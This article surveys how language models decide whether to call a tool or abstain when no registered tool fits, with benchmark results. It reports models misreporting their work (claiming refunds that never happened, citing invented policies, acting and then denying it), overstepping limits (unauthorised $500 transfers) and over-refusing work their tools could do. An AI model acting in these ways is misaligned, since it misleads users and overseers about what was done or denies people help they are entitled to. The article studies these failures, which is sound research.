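# Open-set recognition and abstention in language-model tool selection

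## What should a model do when none of its tools fits the request?

Tool calling, also known as function calling, lets a language model use other software, for example to query a live database or make a payment. A developer gives the model a list of tools, and for each request the model either answers in words or names a tool and fills in its inputs. Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara (2025) observe in *When2Call* that most benchmarks of this skill cover the case where the right tool is on the list and the user has supplied all the inputs it needs.

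When none of the available tools fits a request, many models call one anyway. Machine-learning researchers have studied a similar problem for years as open-set recognition, in which a classifier must sort inputs into the categories it has learned and reject inputs that belong to none of them. A model with tools can do the equivalent of rejecting an input by abstaining, which means making no call and telling the user that the available tools can't do what they asked.

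### From request to result

Every tool has a definition. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* lists the main fields as a name, a description of when and how to use the tool, and a schema that specifies the tool's parameters (the inputs it accepts) and their types. The full list of definitions is called the registry.

A payments company's assistant might have a registry of two tools. `transfer_funds` moves an amount from one account to another, and `get_balance` returns how much an account holds. A customer asks for a refund of a $40 charge. Neither tool can do this, because a refund reverses a particular past charge. This is an out-of-registry request, meaning one that needs a tool but that no tool in the registry can fulfil.

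The application first decides which tool definitions to show the model. These are the visible tools. It can show all of a small registry, but each definition takes up space in the model's input, and the developer pays for that space. OpenAI suggests showing fewer than 20 tools at the start of a turn, and offers a search tool that newer models can use to load others when needed. *NTILC* (2026), a method for tool selection, keeps the registry out of the prompt. The model describes the task in plain language, and a search over an index returns the nearest tool. Permissions can also shorten the list. Under the Model Context Protocol, a standard way for servers to offer tools to models, a server may show each caller only the tools that the caller has permission to use.

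Next, the model processes the request and the visible definitions and produces either ordinary text or a structured call, which consists of a tool's name and values for its parameters. The model never runs anything itself, as Anthropic explains in *How tool use works*. The application (or, for some built-in tools, the model's provider) executes the call and sends the result back to the model, which writes a final answer or makes another call.

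By default, OpenAI's models may make no call, one call or several. A developer can rule out abstention by setting `tool_choice` to "required", which forces the model to make at least one call. The assistant would then have to respond to the refund request by calling `transfer_funds` or `get_balance`.

### What can happen to the refund request

Suppose the model calls `transfer_funds` with an amount of 40. This is substitution, which means calling a registered tool that doesn't do what the user asked, usually because it resembles the tool they needed. The tool name is real and the arguments have the right types, so the call passes every format check and the application runs it. This moves $40 between two accounts but leaves the original charge in place.

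The model might instead call `issue_refund`, a sensible name for a tool that doesn't exist. In *Reducing Tool Hallucination via Reliability Alignment*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) classify both this and calling an unrelated tool as "tool type hallucination". The two errors are worth separating because ordinary software catches an invented name but lets a call to a real, unrelated tool through. OpenAI's sample code, for instance, raises an error when the model calls an unknown function, so no refund is issued.

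Besides inventing a tool, a model can fabricate a result that no tool returned, and this may produce no error to catch. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) describes an airline agent that told a customer it had refunded $686 to their card when the database had no record of a refund. Advani calls this false success, a mismatch between the agent's claim of completion and the actual state of the system. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026) uses the term fabricated detail for concrete content that requires evidence the model never received. A made-up reference number for the $40 refund would be an example. Substitution can also end in false success if the model announces a refund because a transfer succeeded.

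The program that runs the model can share the fault when no tool is called. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026), proprietary models produced 469 wrong runs that contained no tool call. In 462 of them, the model had written a tool request and a final answer in the same stretch of output. The program gave priority to the final answer and stopped before running the tool, so the user got the model's prediction of the result. Qwen2.5-14B, a smaller model, issued tool calls in 61% of its runs under that program and in 93.5% under native function calling.

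The assistant can't refund any charge, so asking "Which charge do you mean?" would trouble the customer for nothing, even though it looks more careful. Ross and colleagues reserve follow-up questions for requests where the fitting tool is available but a required input is missing, and *RealControlBench* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same rule. The rule leaves out at least one reasonable case, where the answer would settle whether any tool fits. For example, a customer who writes "get my $40 back" might mean money they moved to a savings account last week, which `transfer_funds` could return.

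For the refund request as it stands, the assistant should make no call and say plainly that it can't issue refunds with the tools it has. The reason it gives has to be true. Sethi and Kenzhebayev (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, tested models whose tools returned unusable results, and counted a response as dishonest if it declined by citing an invented policy or capability limit. An assistant that invents a rule such as "we don't refund charges under $50" does harm even though it makes no wrong call, because the customer may give up on money that a person at the company would have returned.

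Declining a refund request is correct when no registered tool can issue refunds, but it becomes an over-refusal if the registry contains a working `issue_refund`. An over-refusal means declining a request that a registered tool could have fulfilled, so grading a refusal requires checking the registry. In Cai and colleagues' benchmark, a scripted turn adds the missing tool after the model abstains, and the model then has to call it. Xu and colleagues train models to prefer a correct call to holding back, and holding back to a hallucinated call. Without the first preference, a model could score perfectly by declining everything.

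### Four situations that are easy to confuse

When a customer asks for a refund, the assistant is right to abstain if the company has no refund tool anywhere in its registry. *System 1 agents* (2026) labels each request with the tool whose execution would fulfil it, or with "no tool" if the request is outside the scope of every tool. By this test, the refund request would be labelled "no tool", because running `transfer_funds` wouldn't give the customer a refund, however similar the two operations are.

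The registry may also contain `issue_refund` even though the application didn't show it to the model. If the model has a search tool, it should search before it declines. Otherwise it can only abstain, and the customer gets an over-refusal caused by a mistake in the step that picked the visible tools. In a system like *NTILC*, the prompt contains no tool list, so the model can't detect a missing tool unless the search returns some sign of a poor match. If permissions hid the tool, the model is right to abstain, and someone with the right permissions may have to take over. In all of these cases, the model should say "I can't issue refunds with the tools available to me" rather than "This company has no way to refund you", because nothing in its input supports the broader claim.

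A tool can also be unseen, meaning that it is registered and visible to the model but never appeared in its training. The model should use the tool's definition to call it. It shouldn't decline because the tool is new, even though Anthropic reports that Claude calls tools with schemas from its training more reliably than custom tools that do the same thing.

A tool-selection system can be called "open-world" even if it cannot abstain. In *RaTA-Tool*, Mattioli, Turri and colleagues (2026) use the term for systems that can select tools absent from their training. They trained their own system on 826 tools and tested it on 94 others, but it still returns a best match for every query. Given the refund request and the two-tool registry, it would have to pick one of the two. Ross and colleagues point out the reverse case, in which a model may have seen a weather tool in training but be deployed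 without one, and might call the missing tool anyway.

Some requests need no tool. If the customer asks how a refund differs from a chargeback, the model can and should answer from general knowledge. Anthropic puts summarisation and translation in the same class. A system that declined whenever it found no matching tool would wrongly refuse to explain chargebacks. The $40 refund does need a tool, so a model that answered directly and claimed to have issued it would be fabricating. Every question in *When2Call* also needs a tool, because Ross and colleagues filtered out the ones that a model could answer unaided.

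They also note that two other benchmarks, ToolSandbox and the irrelevance category of BFCL (the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard), check only whether the model made a call. A model that makes no call therefore gets the same score whether it honestly abstains or invents a confirmation.

### Closed and open sets, near and far unknowns

A closed-set selector assumes that one of its known options is right. Often the assumption sits in the problem statement. *NTILC* sets the task as identifying the tool in the registry that satisfies the request, which presupposes that there is one. In *RaTA-Tool* the assumption takes the form of a formula:

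$$t^* = \arg\max_{t \in \mathcal{T}} \text{sim}(\tilde{d}, d_t)$$

Here $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of tools, $\tilde{d}$ is a description of the user's task, $d_t$ is the description of tool $t$, and sim measures how similar the two descriptions are. Every non-empty set has a highest-scoring tool, so the formula returns one even when the best match is poor.

An open-set selector can decide that no tool fits. It commonly does so by computing a rejection score for each request and comparing it with a threshold. The agent in *System 1 agents*, for example, declined when the probability of a positive answer was below 0.5. Geng, Huang and Chen (2018), in *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition*, warn against confusing open-set recognition with older classifiers that abstain when their confidence is low. Those classifiers still assume that one of the known classes is right. Given the refund request,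 such a classifier may score `transfer_funds` far above `get_balance` and choose it confidently, even though it's the wrong tool.

Geng and colleagues also sort classes by what information about them was available in training. An "unknown known" class has a description but no training examples, roughly like an unseen tool in the registry. An "unknown unknown" class has neither, which makes it the closest match for the missing refund tool, though a loose one. Refund tools are common (OpenAI's guide lists issuing refunds among its first examples), and a language model's training data probably contains many references to them. The refund tool is unknown only relative to the registry, which a developer can change between requests.

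For the same reason, open-set selection isn't quite the same as out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, which means deciding whether an input differs from a model's training or calibration data. "Please refund my $40" is ordinary English, so a detector that compared it with the model's training text would probably not flag it, even if no tool can issue refunds. *OpenOOD* (2022), a benchmark for such detectors, leaves the definition of the distribution to the application. For tool selection, a sensible definition has to start from the requests that the current registry can serve.

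A missing tool is harder to notice when it closely resembles a known one. A request for such a tool, like the refund, is called a near unknown. A far unknown is a request for a tool that resembles none of the known ones, as when the same customer asks the payments assistant to crop a photo. Researchers in image recognition use the same terms. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, *OpenOOD* treats photographs of other objects as near and handwritten digits as far, since the digits differ in style as well as in meaning.

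Near cases tend to be harder for existing detectors, according to *Can We Ignore Labels In Out of Distribution Detection?* (2025), which adds an even closer "adjacent" kind, such as the same face with a different expression. The refund request is arguably that close, because it supplies an amount and implies an account, which are most of the inputs to `transfer_funds`. Ross and colleagues wanted this sort of closeness in *When2Call*, where in one example the model gets a database of student records and a request for the students' grades. The tools in BFCL's irrelevance category are often unrelated to the request, so a good score there is weak evidence that a model will handle the refund request correctly.

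### What a wrong call costs

If the assistant wrongly calls `get_balance`, the customer waits a moment longer and may get a number they didn't ask for, but their accounts don't change. A wrong call to `transfer_funds` moves money. Undoing it takes a second transfer, which may depend on the recipient's cooperation, and the customer's next payment can bounce in the meantime. If the application retries after a timeout, it may send the money twice. Xu and colleagues make the general point that incorrect tool use carries more risk than a false sentence because it can do tangible damage in settings such as databases, robotics and scientific experiments.

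The Model Context Protocol (2026) describes annotations that let a server mark this difference. They state whether a tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, and whether an application can safely repeat a call with the same arguments. A tool without annotations counts as able to write, potentially destructive and unsafe to repeat. An application can then run a balance lookup without asking and have the user confirm a transfer. The annotations are only hints, and a server can label a tool read-only even if it deletes files. An accurate label would not reveal a substitution either, because `transfer_funds` can carry the correct warning and still be the wrong tool. A user who reads the confirmation prompt has a chance to notice the mistake.

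The scoring rule that Xu and colleagues use implies one threshold for how sure a system should be before it calls a tool. A task earns 20 points for success and none for failure, and loses 10 for a hallucination, with a further deduction for surplus calls. If we ignore surplus calls, assume that a fitting tool always succeeds, and let $p$ be the probability that the tool fits, calling scores $20p - 10(1-p)$ points on average. Giving up scores 0, so calling is better whenever $p$ is above 1/3. That threshold is defensible for `get_balance` but reckless for `transfer_funds`, and the rule deducts the same 10 points for both. If the deduction were 200 for tools that move money (an arbitrary figure), calling would be better only when $p$ is above about 0.91.

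## How often do models decline when no tool fits?

In tests from 2026, the better models decline about three-quarters or more of the requests that no available tool can fulfil, and several others decline fewer than half. The requests in these tests are artificial, because researchers need to be sure that no tool fits. They can show the model unrelated tools, write a request that the tools almost fit, or take a solvable task and remove the tool it needs. The method affects how hard the test is and whether a model can score well by refusing everything.

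### Unrelated tools

The easiest way to test whether a model declines is to give it a request with unrelated tools, as the irrelevance categories in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* mostly do. Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025) present BFCL as the standard test that function calling had lacked. EvalScope's *bfcl v4* documentation page lists 1,124 irrelevance items out of 5,106.

Irrelevance items make up 22% of the benchmark. They count for only 10% of the overall score, according to LLM Reference's *BFCL*, a page that tracks leaderboard results. A model that called a tool on every irrelevance item would therefore lose ten points out of 100, and it could make up some of them by doing slightly better on ordinary calls.

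*The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (Zeng, You and colleagues, 2026) reports average irrelevance scores of 80.2% for top-tier models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, and 62.5% for open-source ones. On average, a top-tier model called an irrelevant tool for about one request in five, even though most of these requests are far unknowns and ought to be easy. Ross and colleagues had described the category as beginning to saturate, and measured 83.8% for GPT-4o on an earlier version of the benchmark. The newer average suggests that models had more room to improve than they thought, though the two versions differ and some models may score well above the average.

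Any reply without a call counts as correct in this category, so a model that never used tools would score 100%. Its failure to use them would show up only in the rest of the benchmark.

### Requests that almost fit a tool

When2Call has harder mismatches and a finer scoring scheme. For each question, the model can call a tool, ask a follow-up question, say it's unable to answer, or answer directly. A direct answer is always wrong, because every question needs a tool. Of the 3,652 test questions, a tool call is right for 1,295 (35%), a follow-up question for 1,062 (29%), and "unable to answer" for 1,295 (35%).

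Ross and colleagues built the test from human-written BFCL questions. They kept each original question as a case where calling the tool is right. To make an unanswerable version, they gave Mixtral 8x22B, an open language model, a tool's definition and asked it to write a related question that the tool couldn't answer. Given `transfer_funds`, it might well have written our refund request. For the follow-up version, they chose one required input and had Mixtral rewrite the question without it.

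For open models, the study calculated the length-adjusted probability of four prewritten answers, each of a different type, and counted the most probable as the model's choice. This method takes little compute and is repeatable, but the model only has to recognise a good refusal, not write one. Closed models don't expose the necessary probabilities, so they wrote their own answers to a sample of 300 questions, and GPT-4-Turbo sorted those answers into the four types.

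All the models date from around 2024, and none did well. The eight open models chose correctly on 43% to 51% of questions, compared with the 35% that always picking "unable to answer" would have scored. GPT-4-Turbo reached 64% on the smaller sample and GPT-4o 61%.

Llama models called tools far too often. Qwen and xLAM models were often right not to call a tool, but they then answered directly or asked for more information, and very rarely responded that they couldn't help. In the refund case, a Llama model would tend to move the money, while a Qwen model might announce a refund or ask which charge the customer meant. BFCL's irrelevance score would count only the Llama model's response as an error.

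This probably explains why the two tests can rank models so differently. xLAM 7B scored 79.8% on BFCL irrelevance and 42.7% on When2Call. GPT-4-Turbo scored 35.6% on BFCL irrelevance but had the best When2Call score of the three closed models.

Ross and colleagues also included questions with no tools, so any tool call was made up. GPT-4o called a tool in 26% of these cases and Llama 3.1 8B in 67%. The GPT-4o figure is rough because the sample for closed models had only 18 such questions.

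Because Mixtral wrote much of the data, some of it is wrong. When the researchers checked a subset by hand, they judged 92% of the questions and 94% of the answers to be good. Errors at that rate matter little when models score 50%, but they would make it hard to tell two very good models apart.

### Taking the needed tool away

A question written to be unanswerable may still have an answer that its writer overlooked. The older remedy was to have people check, as with the 2024 benchmark ToolBeHonest, where domain experts inspected each task and marked what the tools couldn't do. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that frontier models of the time scored only 37–45% at recognising ToolBeHonest's unsolvable tasks. Expert checking is slow, though, and ToolBeHonest tests only whether models can judge if a task is solvable, without running any tools.

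Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, automate most of the work with a method called FeasiGen. They start from tasks that models can already solve and find out which tools the solutions have in common. GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 each attempt a task $i$ with its set of tools $\mathcal{T}_i$. If $S_i^{(j)}$ is the set of tools that model $j$ used in a successful run, the critical tools are those that appear in every such set, and the researchers remove them:

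$$C_i = \bigcap_{j} S_i^{(j)}, \qquad \mathcal{T}_i' = \mathcal{T}_i \setminus C_i$$

Suppose the payments registry also held `find_charge` and a working `issue_refund`. One model looks up the charge and then refunds it, another checks the balance before refunding, and a third issues the refund directly. All three use only `issue_refund` in common, so FeasiGen removes it and leaves `find_charge`, `get_balance` and `transfer_funds`. These tools are still related to the request, so the request becomes a near unknown that no one had to write by hand.

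The researchers applied this to 2,327 tasks from four existing benchmarks and kept the 1,036 where all three models succeeded and shared the same critical tools. Two annotators checked a sample of 283 and confirmed that 94.7% were infeasible. In eight of the other 15 tasks, another tool could do the same job. For example, FeasiGen had removed a dictionary but left a wiki and a search engine. In two more, the user's request already contained the information the removed tool would have looked up.

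Cheng and colleagues score models by their false continue rate, the share of infeasible tasks that the model fails to declare infeasible. GPT-5.5 had the lowest average rate at 23.5%, followed by GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, at 24.3%. The other seven models ranged from 44.7% to 73.9%, and Qwen3.5-9B had the highest rate. These are averages over the four source benchmarks, and rates varied widely between benchmarks. On τ-bench, which is closest to the refund request because it simulates customer service for shops and airlines, GPT-5.5 continued on 35.5% of the infeasible tasks and DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 99.1% (106 of 107).

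Bigger models weren't reliably better. The 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model continued on 48.9% of tasks, while the 122-billion-parameter model continued on 57.8%. Llama 3.1 also did worse at 405 billion parameters than at 70 billion.

These rates look bad, even though the test was easy in at least one respect. A system message told every model to assess whether the available tools were sufficient, to reply with "STOP" and a reason if they weren't, and to avoid workarounds using unrelated tools. An ordinary assistant may have no such instruction. A rate of 23.5% with the instruction is therefore a poor guide to how a model behaves without it, and I would expect the rate without it to be higher.

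However, a model can also count as falsely continuing without calling any tool, if it offers partial help such as a list of outside services to try. When Cheng and colleagues examined 100 false positives by hand, 91 had gone straight to a final answer without calling any required tool. They say the models completed these tasks correctly, perhaps from memorised benchmark answers. This is hard to accept because, for every model, they report the same number of "correct completions" as false continuations (223 for GPT-5.5). At least some of those answers were probably fabrications, like telling a customer that a refund has gone through.

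### Does a separate planner help?

Cheng and colleagues also tested pairs of models, in which a planner breaks the task down and lists the capabilities it needs, and an executor makes the calls. To summarise the benefit, they cite DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose false continue rate, averaged over the four benchmarks, fell from 54.6% alone to 17.5% with GPT-5.5 as its planner. GPT-5.5's rate was 23.5% by itself, so much of the fall may come from giving the decision to a model that is better at making it.

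The other pairs make a stronger case for planning:

| Model | False continue rate alone | False continue rate as planner |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 23.5% | 12.6–17.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.3% | 15.8–19.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.6% | 7.3% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 57.8% | 2.6–4.1% |

All four models did better as planners, and the two that were worst alone became the best. Having to list the necessary capabilities before acting may well make a gap easier to notice. But Qwen3.5-122B may also have become too quick to stop. The researchers ran the pairs only on tasks labeled infeasible, where a planner that always stopped would get a perfect 0%. The human check suggests about 5% of these tasks still had a working tool, so a perfect planner would have continued on roughly that many. A rate of 2.6% probably means the pair declined some tasks it could have done.

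The over-refusal rate for individual models is also missing. Cheng and colleagues report a combined score that includes the original, solvable tasks, but stopping on a solvable task and attempting it unsuccessfully count as the same failure. GPT-5.5 completed 51.1% of the solvable tasks and DeepSeek-V4-Pro completed 59.6%. GPT-5.5's greater caution could explain some of that gap, or the gap could be unrelated to refusals.

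### The same task with and without its tool

Liu and colleagues deal with this problem in their benchmark, AgentAbstain, by building every task in two versions. In the should-act version, the model has everything it needs. The should-abstain version changes one thing, which makes acting wrong. For the refund request, it would remove `issue_refund` from the registry and keep the customer, the accounts and the wording the same. The benchmark has 263 such pairs.

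Its main measure is paired accuracy, the share of pairs in which the model gets both versions right. A model that always refuses passes every should-abstain version and fails every should-act version, so its paired accuracy is 0%, although its average accuracy over all 526 tasks would be 50%. A model that ignores the request and acts with probability $p$ passes both versions with probability $p(1-p)$, which is at most 1/4.

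The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached a paired accuracy of 59.5%, and Claude Opus 4.7 was practically level at 59.4%. But these totals cover eight reasons to abstain, including ambiguous instructions and contradictory evidence. Only the category "Insufficient Tools" removes a tool that the task needs and leaves no substitute. It was the easiest of the eight, with a mean paired accuracy of 67%, against 28% for conflicting evidence. Anyone interested in missing tools should use the category's own figures, a selection of which follows:

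| Model | Paired accuracy, "Insufficient Tools" | Abstained when it had passed the should-act version |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.7% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86.1% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.4% | 77.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 72.1% | 81.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 55.6% | 57.2% |
| GPT-4o | 38.0% | 47.5% |

The last column helps explain the paired scores. Claude Opus 4.7 abstained correctly in every pair whose should-act version it had passed, so it lost points only by failing tasks it had the tools for. Some of those failures may be over-refusals, and others may be incomplete attempts. GPT-5.5 has a similar paired score for nearly the opposite reason. Dividing its two figures suggests it passed about 97% of the should-act versions, but it often carried on after the tool was removed.

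Three of these models also appear in the FeasiGen results, so the two tests can be roughly compared. GPT-5.5 stopped on 76.5% of FeasiGen's infeasible tasks and abstained in 77.8% of the cases here. The figures for GPT-OSS-120B are 75.7% and 81.7%, and for DeepSeek-V4-Pro 45.4% and 57.2%. The tasks and prompts differ, so the close match for GPT-5.5 is partly luck. Still, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored well below the other two on both tests, which makes it less likely that its poor result is a quirk of one benchmark.

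Liu and colleagues define abstention more carefully than most. In tasks that would change something, such as an account balance, a model counts as abstaining only if a program finds no forbidden call in the log and GPT-5.4 judges that the model's final message declines. Across all eight categories, models abstained in 59.9% of the runs where they should have. In another 17.8% they took no forbidden action but never told the user that they were declining. In 2.6% they acted and then claimed that they hadn't. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, for instance, made unauthorised $500 transfers in the simulation after acknowledging that a verification tool was missing.

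The category results are imprecise. Each category has only 30 to 39 pairs and each model attempted each task once, so a single pair can shift a score by about three points. GPT-5.4 was the sole judge for tasks that only ask for information. It also generated the tasks and was one of the 17 models tested, though its verdicts agreed closely with those of human annotators and of judges from two other model families. Under the general definition of abstention, a request for clarification also counts, though it would be the wrong reply to a customer whose refund no tool can issue.

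### What the rates mean in ordinary traffic

Half of AgentAbstain's tasks and about a third of When2Call's questions call for abstention. The designers chose those shares, and a real assistant will probably receive a much smaller share of such requests. Suppose the payments assistant receives 1,000 requests, 50 of them out-of-registry. If it wrongly calls a tool for 24% of those 50, it makes 12 wrong calls. If it also refuses 3% of the 950 requests it could have fulfilled, it makes 28 or 29 needless refusals.

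The 24% is close to GPT-5.5's false continue rate, if every continuation counts as a wrong call, and the 3% is an assumption. With these numbers, the assistant refuses about 66 requests, and more than 40% of those refusals are needless, even though the over-refusal rate is only 3%. On a benchmark with equal numbers of both kinds of request, the same assistant would make 120 wrong calls and 15 needless refusals per 1,000 requests. A developer who saw only the benchmark result would conclude that wrong calls were the main problem.

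If a share $\pi$ of requests is out-of-registry, wrong calls outnumber needless refusals only when the false-call rate is more than $(1-\pi)/\pi$ times the over-refusal rate. This factor is 19 when $\pi$ is 5% and 1 when $\pi$ is 50%.

Suppose a stricter prompt halves the false-call rate to 12% but raises the over-refusal rate from 3% to 4%. The assistant then makes six fewer wrong calls and nine or ten more needless refusals. The stricter prompt is worse if the wrong calls are balance lookups but probably better if they are transfers. To decide, the developer needs both error rates and the share of out-of-registry requests in the assistant's own traffic, which no benchmark can supply.

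## Why do models call a similar tool instead of declining?

A request can contain every input the wrong tool requires, as the refund request nearly does for `transfer_funds`. In experiments on small open models, including every required input in the request raised the rate of wrong calls from almost zero to about 40%.

Models also favour tools whose descriptions resemble the request and tools that appeared often in their training. Most studies of these preferences include the right tool among the options, so they explain why a model picks the wrong tool better than why it fails to decline.

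### A request that fills the wrong tool's parameters

Models tend to call an irrelevant tool when the user's request supplies values for its parameters. *Do LLMs Know Tool Irrelevance?* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) calls this structural alignment bias. In its main example, a user asks whether *Spider-Man: Miles Morales* is on sale on the Canadian PlayStation Store. The only tool is `check_nintendo_switch_game_on_sale`, which takes a `game_title` and a `region`. The request supplies both, so the model tends to call the tool, even though it checks the wrong shop.

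The formal definition separates what a tool is for from what it takes as input. Let $f_t$ be the function of tool $t$ and $g_q$ the goal of request $q$. The tool is irrelevant if $f_t \not\equiv g_q$, meaning that it doesn't help the user reach the goal. Let $\mathcal{P}_t$ be the tool's parameters and $\mathcal{A}_q$ the details in the request. Structural alignment is then a yes-or-no value:

$$b_{t,q} = \mathbb{I}(\mathcal{A}_q \cong \mathcal{P}_t)$$

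The value is 1 if each detail pairs validly with exactly one parameter and no parameter is left over, and 0 otherwise. In the example, the game title and "Canadian" fill the two parameters, so the value is 1 even though the tool is irrelevant. The definition counts "PlayStation" as part of the goal, so it doesn't need a parameter. In ordinary requests, it won't always be obvious which words are details and which belong to the goal.

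The paper's introduction also mentions a user who wants a refund when the model has only a tool for transferring funds. The user's request may match only some of the tool's parameters. For example, "Refund my $40 charge" includes an amount but not both accounts, whereas "Refund $40 from the gym to my current account" includes the amount, source and destination, which are all `transfer_funds` requires.

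### Testing parameter match separately from purpose

Liu, Lin and colleagues argue that earlier tests mostly paired requests with random tools. A random tool has the wrong purpose and usually the wrong parameters, so a model could pass by checking the parameters alone. Their dataset, SABEval, contains tools with the wrong purpose but the right parameters.

To build it, they took tools from BFCL and another benchmark, ACEBench, and turned each into a template. For instance, a tool that finds a basketball player's profile by name became a template with the sport left blank. Filling in "soccer" or "cricket" produces sibling tools with identical parameters but mutually exclusive purposes. GPT-4o wrote requests for each sibling, and the researchers paired those requests with a different sibling. The 101 templates, with 10 pairings each and five requests per pairing, give 5,050 cases. No case includes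 a tool that fits the request, so every call is an error.

They also made four harder versions by adding one to four parameters to each template, with requests that supplied values for all of them. To score a case, they checked whether a model's most probable first output was the marker that opens a tool call. This table shows how often it was:

| Model | Random tool | Matching parameters | Four more matching parameters |
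|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.16% | 40.0% | 89.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.04% | 34.3% | 83.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.04% | 41.9% | 90.4% |
| ToolACE-2.5-8B | 0.12% | 40.7% | 71.5% |
| Watt-Tool-8B | 0.00% | 10.5% | 40.0% |

The call rates for random tools are far lower than those on BFCL. In Zeng and colleagues' results, open-source models called a tool on more than a third of BFCL's irrelevance items. The models, prompts and scoring differ, but a gap this large suggests that many of BFCL's irrelevant tools are closer to the request than randomly chosen ones would be.

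Larger models were not less likely to call the wrong tool. In the version with one extra parameter, Qwen3-32B did so in 62.2% of cases, slightly more often than any of the smaller Qwen models. Letting Qwen3-14B reason before it answered reduced its wrong calls, but it still made them in 29% of cases on a small sample.

ToolACE and Watt-Tool are both fine-tuned versions of the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and their prompts are nearly identical, yet ToolACE made about four times as many wrong calls. Liu, Lin and colleagues leave open whether the bias comes from general pre-training or from later training on tools. The gap between these two models suggests that tool training can at least make the bias much stronger or weaker.

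### Do the parameters cause the wrong calls?

Models made more wrong calls when more parameters matched, but longer tool definitions and longer requests might also have caused the increase. To test whether the matches were the cause, the researchers kept each request the same and changed one parameter of the tool. In the PlayStation example, they could replace `region` with `include_dlc` (whether to include downloadable extras), remove `region`, or add `include_dlc` to the two existing parameters. The tool was still useless for PlayStation games in all three cases.

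All three edits reduced wrong calls. Qwen3-8B's wrong-call rate fell from 53.4% to 23.2% when a parameter was replaced, to 26.1% when one was removed, and to 46.2% when one was added. So for the Qwen models, wrong calls fell more when the tool had no parameter for a detail in the request than when the request gave no value for one of the tool's parameters. The edits had a larger effect on Watt-Tool than on Qwen3-8B, and replacing a parameter cut its rate by 83% in relative terms.

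This is good evidence that matching parameters cause some of the wrong calls. They may not explain all of them, because Qwen3-8B still called the tool in 23% of cases after a replacement, compared with 0.04% for random tools. The edited tool often kept other matching parameters, which could account for the difference. Its subject also stayed close to that of the request, since a Nintendo shop and a PlayStation shop both sell games, and the edits didn't vary how similar the subjects were.

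The researchers tested whether similar wording was enough to cause the bias. They moved the user's details out of the parameters and into the tool's description, so that a tool recommending sandals for a given foot condition and gender became one recommending *male* sandals for a given foot condition. Moving four details raised the measured similarity between tool and request from 52 to 63 on a scale of 100, but Qwen3-8B's wrong calls fell from 83% to 57%. Similar wording alone therefore can't explain the bias. Similarity of purpose might still contribute, because the edit barely changes how close a sandal tool's purpose is to a request for hiking shoes.

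### Two competing signals inside the model

Language models pass information between positions in a text through components called attention heads. An attention weight sets how much information a head carries from one position to another. Liu, Lin and colleagues looked for the weights that push a model towards a tool call or away from one. For an input $x$, they measured the push towards a call as:

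$$m_{\text{str}}(x) = \log P(w_{\text{tool}} \mid x) - \max_{w \in \mathcal{R}} \log P(w \mid x)$$

Here $w_{\text{tool}}$ is the marker that opens a call, and $\mathcal{R}$ is a small set of words that usually open a refusal, such as "I" or "The". When $m$ is positive, the model is more likely to start a call than a refusal. The importance of an attention weight $\alpha$ is the change in $m$ when the weight is set to zero. Testing every weight separately would take too long, so the researchers used the approximation $\alpha \cdot \partial m / \partial \alpha$, which they could calculate for all weights at once.

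Many weights affect the decision for reasons unrelated to the bias. To filter these out, the researchers compared importance scores between original cases and edited ones:

- To find the weights that check a tool's purpose, they took cases where a model declined the wrong tool but made a call once they swapped in the right one. They call these weights semantic pathways, and scored them by the push away from a call.
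- To find the weights that match details to parameters, they took cases where a model wrongly called a tool but declined after they replaced a parameter. They call these weights structural pathways.

The researchers kept only the strongest connections of each kind, which for Qwen3-8B meant 23. When a model made a wrong call, its structural pathways were stronger and its semantic pathways weaker than when it declined. Adding matching parameters shifted the balance further towards a call. In the Qwen models, but not in ToolACE or Watt-Tool, the structural pathways concentrated on the part of the prompt that specifies the format of a call.

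If the two pathways compete, changing their strength should change what the model does. The researchers multiplied the semantic weights by 1.1 to 1.5 and the structural weights by 0.5 to 0.9, choosing the factors for each model on separate validation cases. They then tested the models on tools from templates that had not been used to find the pathways. Wrong calls fell by 45.6 percentage points on average, from 56.3% to 10.7%. Adding the instruction "If none of the tools can be used, point it out" to the prompt reduced them by 11.2 points.

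The averages over SABEval's five versions differ sharply by model:

| Model | Unchanged | With the added instruction | With rescaled attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 68.8% | 54.4% | 21.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 61.3% | 45.4% | 7.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 70.1% | 44.7% | 11.8% |
| ToolACE-2.5-8B | 57.5% | 58.2% | 6.6% |
| Watt-Tool-8B | 23.7% | 22.8% | 6.4% |

The 11.2-point figure understates the instruction's effect, because the default prompts for ToolACE and Watt-Tool already contain an almost identical sentence and adding it again did nothing. The three Qwen models had no such sentence, and their rates fell by 18.6 points on average. That is a worthwhile reduction for one line of text, but ToolACE still calls the wrong tool more than half the time with the instruction in its prompt.

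Giving Qwen3-8B a complete example of a correct refusal, including the tool's definition, raised its rate of wrong calls on the basic version from 30.4% to 63.7%. A proposed explanation is that another full tool definition strengthened the bias. A short description of the same refusal left the rate almost unchanged.

Rescaling attention could also stop a model from making calls it should make. On ACEBench tasks that need one tool, accuracy fell by 1.6 points on average, with the largest drop, from 71% to 67%, in Qwen3-8B. Tasks that need several tools at once showed no consistent loss. Suppose that every lost point was a needless refusal, that 5% of an assistant's requests are out-of-registry, and that those requests are as hard as SABEval's. Per 1,000 requests, the assistant would make about 23 fewer wrong calls and 15 more needless refusals, which is a good trade for an assistant that moves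 money.
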